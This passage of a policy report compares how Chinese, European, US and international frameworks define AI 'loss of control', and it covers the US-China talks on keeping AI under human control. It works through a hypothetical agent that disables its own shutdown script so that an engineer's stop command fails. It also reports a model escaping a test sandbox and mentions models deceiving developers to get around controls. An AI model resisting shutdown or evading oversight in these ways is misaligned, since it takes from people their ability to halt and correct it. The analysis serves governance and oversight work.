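The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, distinguishes "active" from "passive" loss of control, a distinction that the Chinese frameworks could use. Loss of control is active when AI systems behave in ways that undermine people's control, and passive when people stop exercising meaningful oversight, perhaps because they trust the systems too much or cannot follow what the systems are doing. The hospital managers who have a stop command and never use it are moving towards the passive kind. Chinese drafters also worry about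 over-reliance, for example in TC260's 2026 ethics guide, but they treat it as an ethical concern and do not call it *shikong*.

### Placement

The Code names four systemic risks that its signatories must assess for every model it covers:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, regardless of its eventual use. The laboratory model with no customers could receive a low grade under TC260's three factors, but the Act would cover it if its training exceeded that threshold and its developer meant to put it on the European market. TC260 also proposed a computing threshold in Framework 1.0 but gave no number.

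The Act applies to companies outside Europe that sell or release their models there, so the European definition could apply to a Chinese developer before its own government adopts a binding one. Developers of models with systemic risk must meet the Act's requirements even if they release the weights openly. A company that declines to sign the Code must show another way that it meets them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classifies loss of control as a malfunction, alongside ordinary unreliability, and separates both from malicious use and from effects on society such as lost jobs. In Framework 3.0, TC260 classifies models that refuse to shut down in much the same way but, unlike the report, still lists the distant scenario of escape among the effects on society.

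American practice is less uniform. NIST's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) does not include loss of control among its twelve risks. The closest is "human-AI configuration", which covers over-reliance and emotional attachment. Researchers have given the subject more prominence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes loss-of-control risk one of the five parts of its chapter on risk assessment, alongside system evaluations and secure infrastructure for testing.

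According to OhmyNews, South Korea regulates AI by where it is used, the United States by how powerful the model is, and China by what the AI does. This distinction fits debates in the US Congress fairly well, which the article describes as centring on audits of developers, kill switches and a ban on superintelligence. It fits China less well, because the binding rules for chatbots there concern what the AI says. It does not fit the EU at all, because the AI Act classifies systems by use and models by computing power.

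The Code has no counterpart to the supply risks in Framework 3.0. TC260 counts foreign export controls among the inherent risks of AI, whereas American officials see such controls as a way to manage AI risk.

### An agent that avoids shutdown

The differences are easiest to see in a single case. Suppose the database agent from the earlier example disables its shutdown script, so an engineer's stop command has no effect and the agent finishes the transfer. The data arrive intact and nobody is hurt.

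| Document | Nearest clause | Does it catch the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | Mechanisms to disengage or deactivate a system | Yes, as a weakness in the company's arrangements |
| EU expert group | Question about a stop button | Partly, since the company had one |
| OECD principles | Override, repair or decommission | Yes; undesired behaviour is enough, without harm |
| EU AI Act | Article 14, stop button | No, because moving a database is not a high-risk use |
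| EU Code of Practice | Loss of control as a systemic risk | Yes, as a risk that the model's developer must assess |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Definition of loss of control | No; the engineer can still cut the power |
| China's agent policy (May 2026) | Detect, intervene, block and recover | Yes, but as guidance |
| Framework 3.0 | Entry 2.1.1(d) and its text box | Yes, and it describes this behaviour |
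| GB/T 45654-2025 | None | No |

TC260's text box is the closest match. In it, the committee also says that such behaviour casts doubt on whether safety evaluations work, a point missing from the Western clauses on stop buttons. But the framework is voluntary.

Article 14, the binding European clause, does not cover this agent because of where the company used it. If the same agent had disabled its stop command while triaging emergency patients, Article 14 would apply in full and the provider would have sold a non-compliant system. The Code covers the behaviour in either setting, but it binds only its signatories and is addressed to the model's developer, and it gives the company with the database no guidance on what to do that night.

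Several of the clauses are weak because they call only for a stop mechanism, which the company had until the agent removed it. An auditor who checked on Monday that the script existed would have approved the system that failed on Tuesday. Article 14 is better worded because it requires that overseers be able to halt the system, which can be tested. The test has to give the agent a reason to resist, such as a reward for finishing, because otherwise it will show only that the command works on an agent with no such reason.

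California law sets a much higher bar, which the database agent does not meet. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. These include "loss of control" of a model, but only if it causes death or injury. A separate provision covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

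### "Getting out of control" in diplomacy

Chinese and American officials began using similar words about AI in September 2026, before their governments had publicly compared definitions. Responding to warnings from the American AI industry, Guo Jiakun of the Chinese foreign ministry called for safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control". The Indian news agency PTI cited, among others, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent.

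Guo was speaking about AI as a whole, so he could have meant a rogue agent, a technology race or the spread of dangerous knowledge. He wanted the United Nations to play the main role in governing AI, and said that "no single country or enterprise" could find effective solutions alone. The day before, Trump had said the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

The two governments nonetheless started to talk. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (Xinhua, 2026) reported on 21 September that their negotiators had discussed AI during trade consultations. After Xi's visit to Washington that week, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan,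 2026) reported that the two sides also agreed on a channel for AI incidents.

The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" (SI) to mean AI in general. In the Beijing AI Principles, as in most research, "superintelligence" means a future system far beyond human ability. According to Stan's article, Trump and Xi agreed on the term. However, China's own statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as reported in The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). A promise about "SI" could therefore be read as covering all AI, including spam filters, or only systems that do not exist yet.

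In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he hoped to use the talks to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that on 19 November Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Principle 1.5 of Framework 3.0 ends with the same phrase.

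The most concrete result so far concerns weapons. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* gives the same account from Bloomberg. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, and Xinhua's readout has only Xi's general sentence.

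The wording is also loose. "Major" leaves out smaller operations, and "launched" leaves out what a system does afterwards. "Involved" could describe an officer who approves a list of targets without time to read it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warned VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. This is automation bias, which European legislators addressed in Article 14. China's 2022 position on autonomous weapons was stricter, requiring that people be able to intervene at any time.

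An earlier agreement was narrower and firmer. In November 2024 Xi and Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the statement. Officers on either side can tell whether a decision is about using a nuclear weapon, but they would have to argue about which operations are major.

Officials who both want "human control" can meet, exchange testing methods and set up a telephone line without first agreeing on what the phrase means. The shared phrase leaves open who supervises developers. Anthropic has advocated placing independent monitors inside AI companies, and Outlook India notes that China has not proposed this, relying instead on duties for developers, state-backed standards and outside testing. The shared vocabulary has not eased the dispute over chip supply either. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the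 US Commerce Department again tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, and Bessent said the agreement on military AI would not affect the competition.

The promised talks had not taken place as of 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported that the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen. Neither Xinhua's readout nor the published accounts of Bessent's CNBC interview mention a formal session there. The presidents expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

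The two sides will need definitions for the incident channel sooner than they did for the speeches. Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly of serious incidents involving its models, but EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. OpenAI's July break-in at Hugging Face would presumably count as a serious incident. CCTV News reported that the UN's scientific panel on AI made it the subject of its first brief in September, under a title about the risk of losing human control. The Chinese model Kimi K3's bypass of a British test sandbox is harder to classify, because it was a loss of control by Li's definition but not by that of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Under Bessent's description, Beijing would be responsible for sending the warning, although the researchers who reported the bypass may well have known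 of it first.
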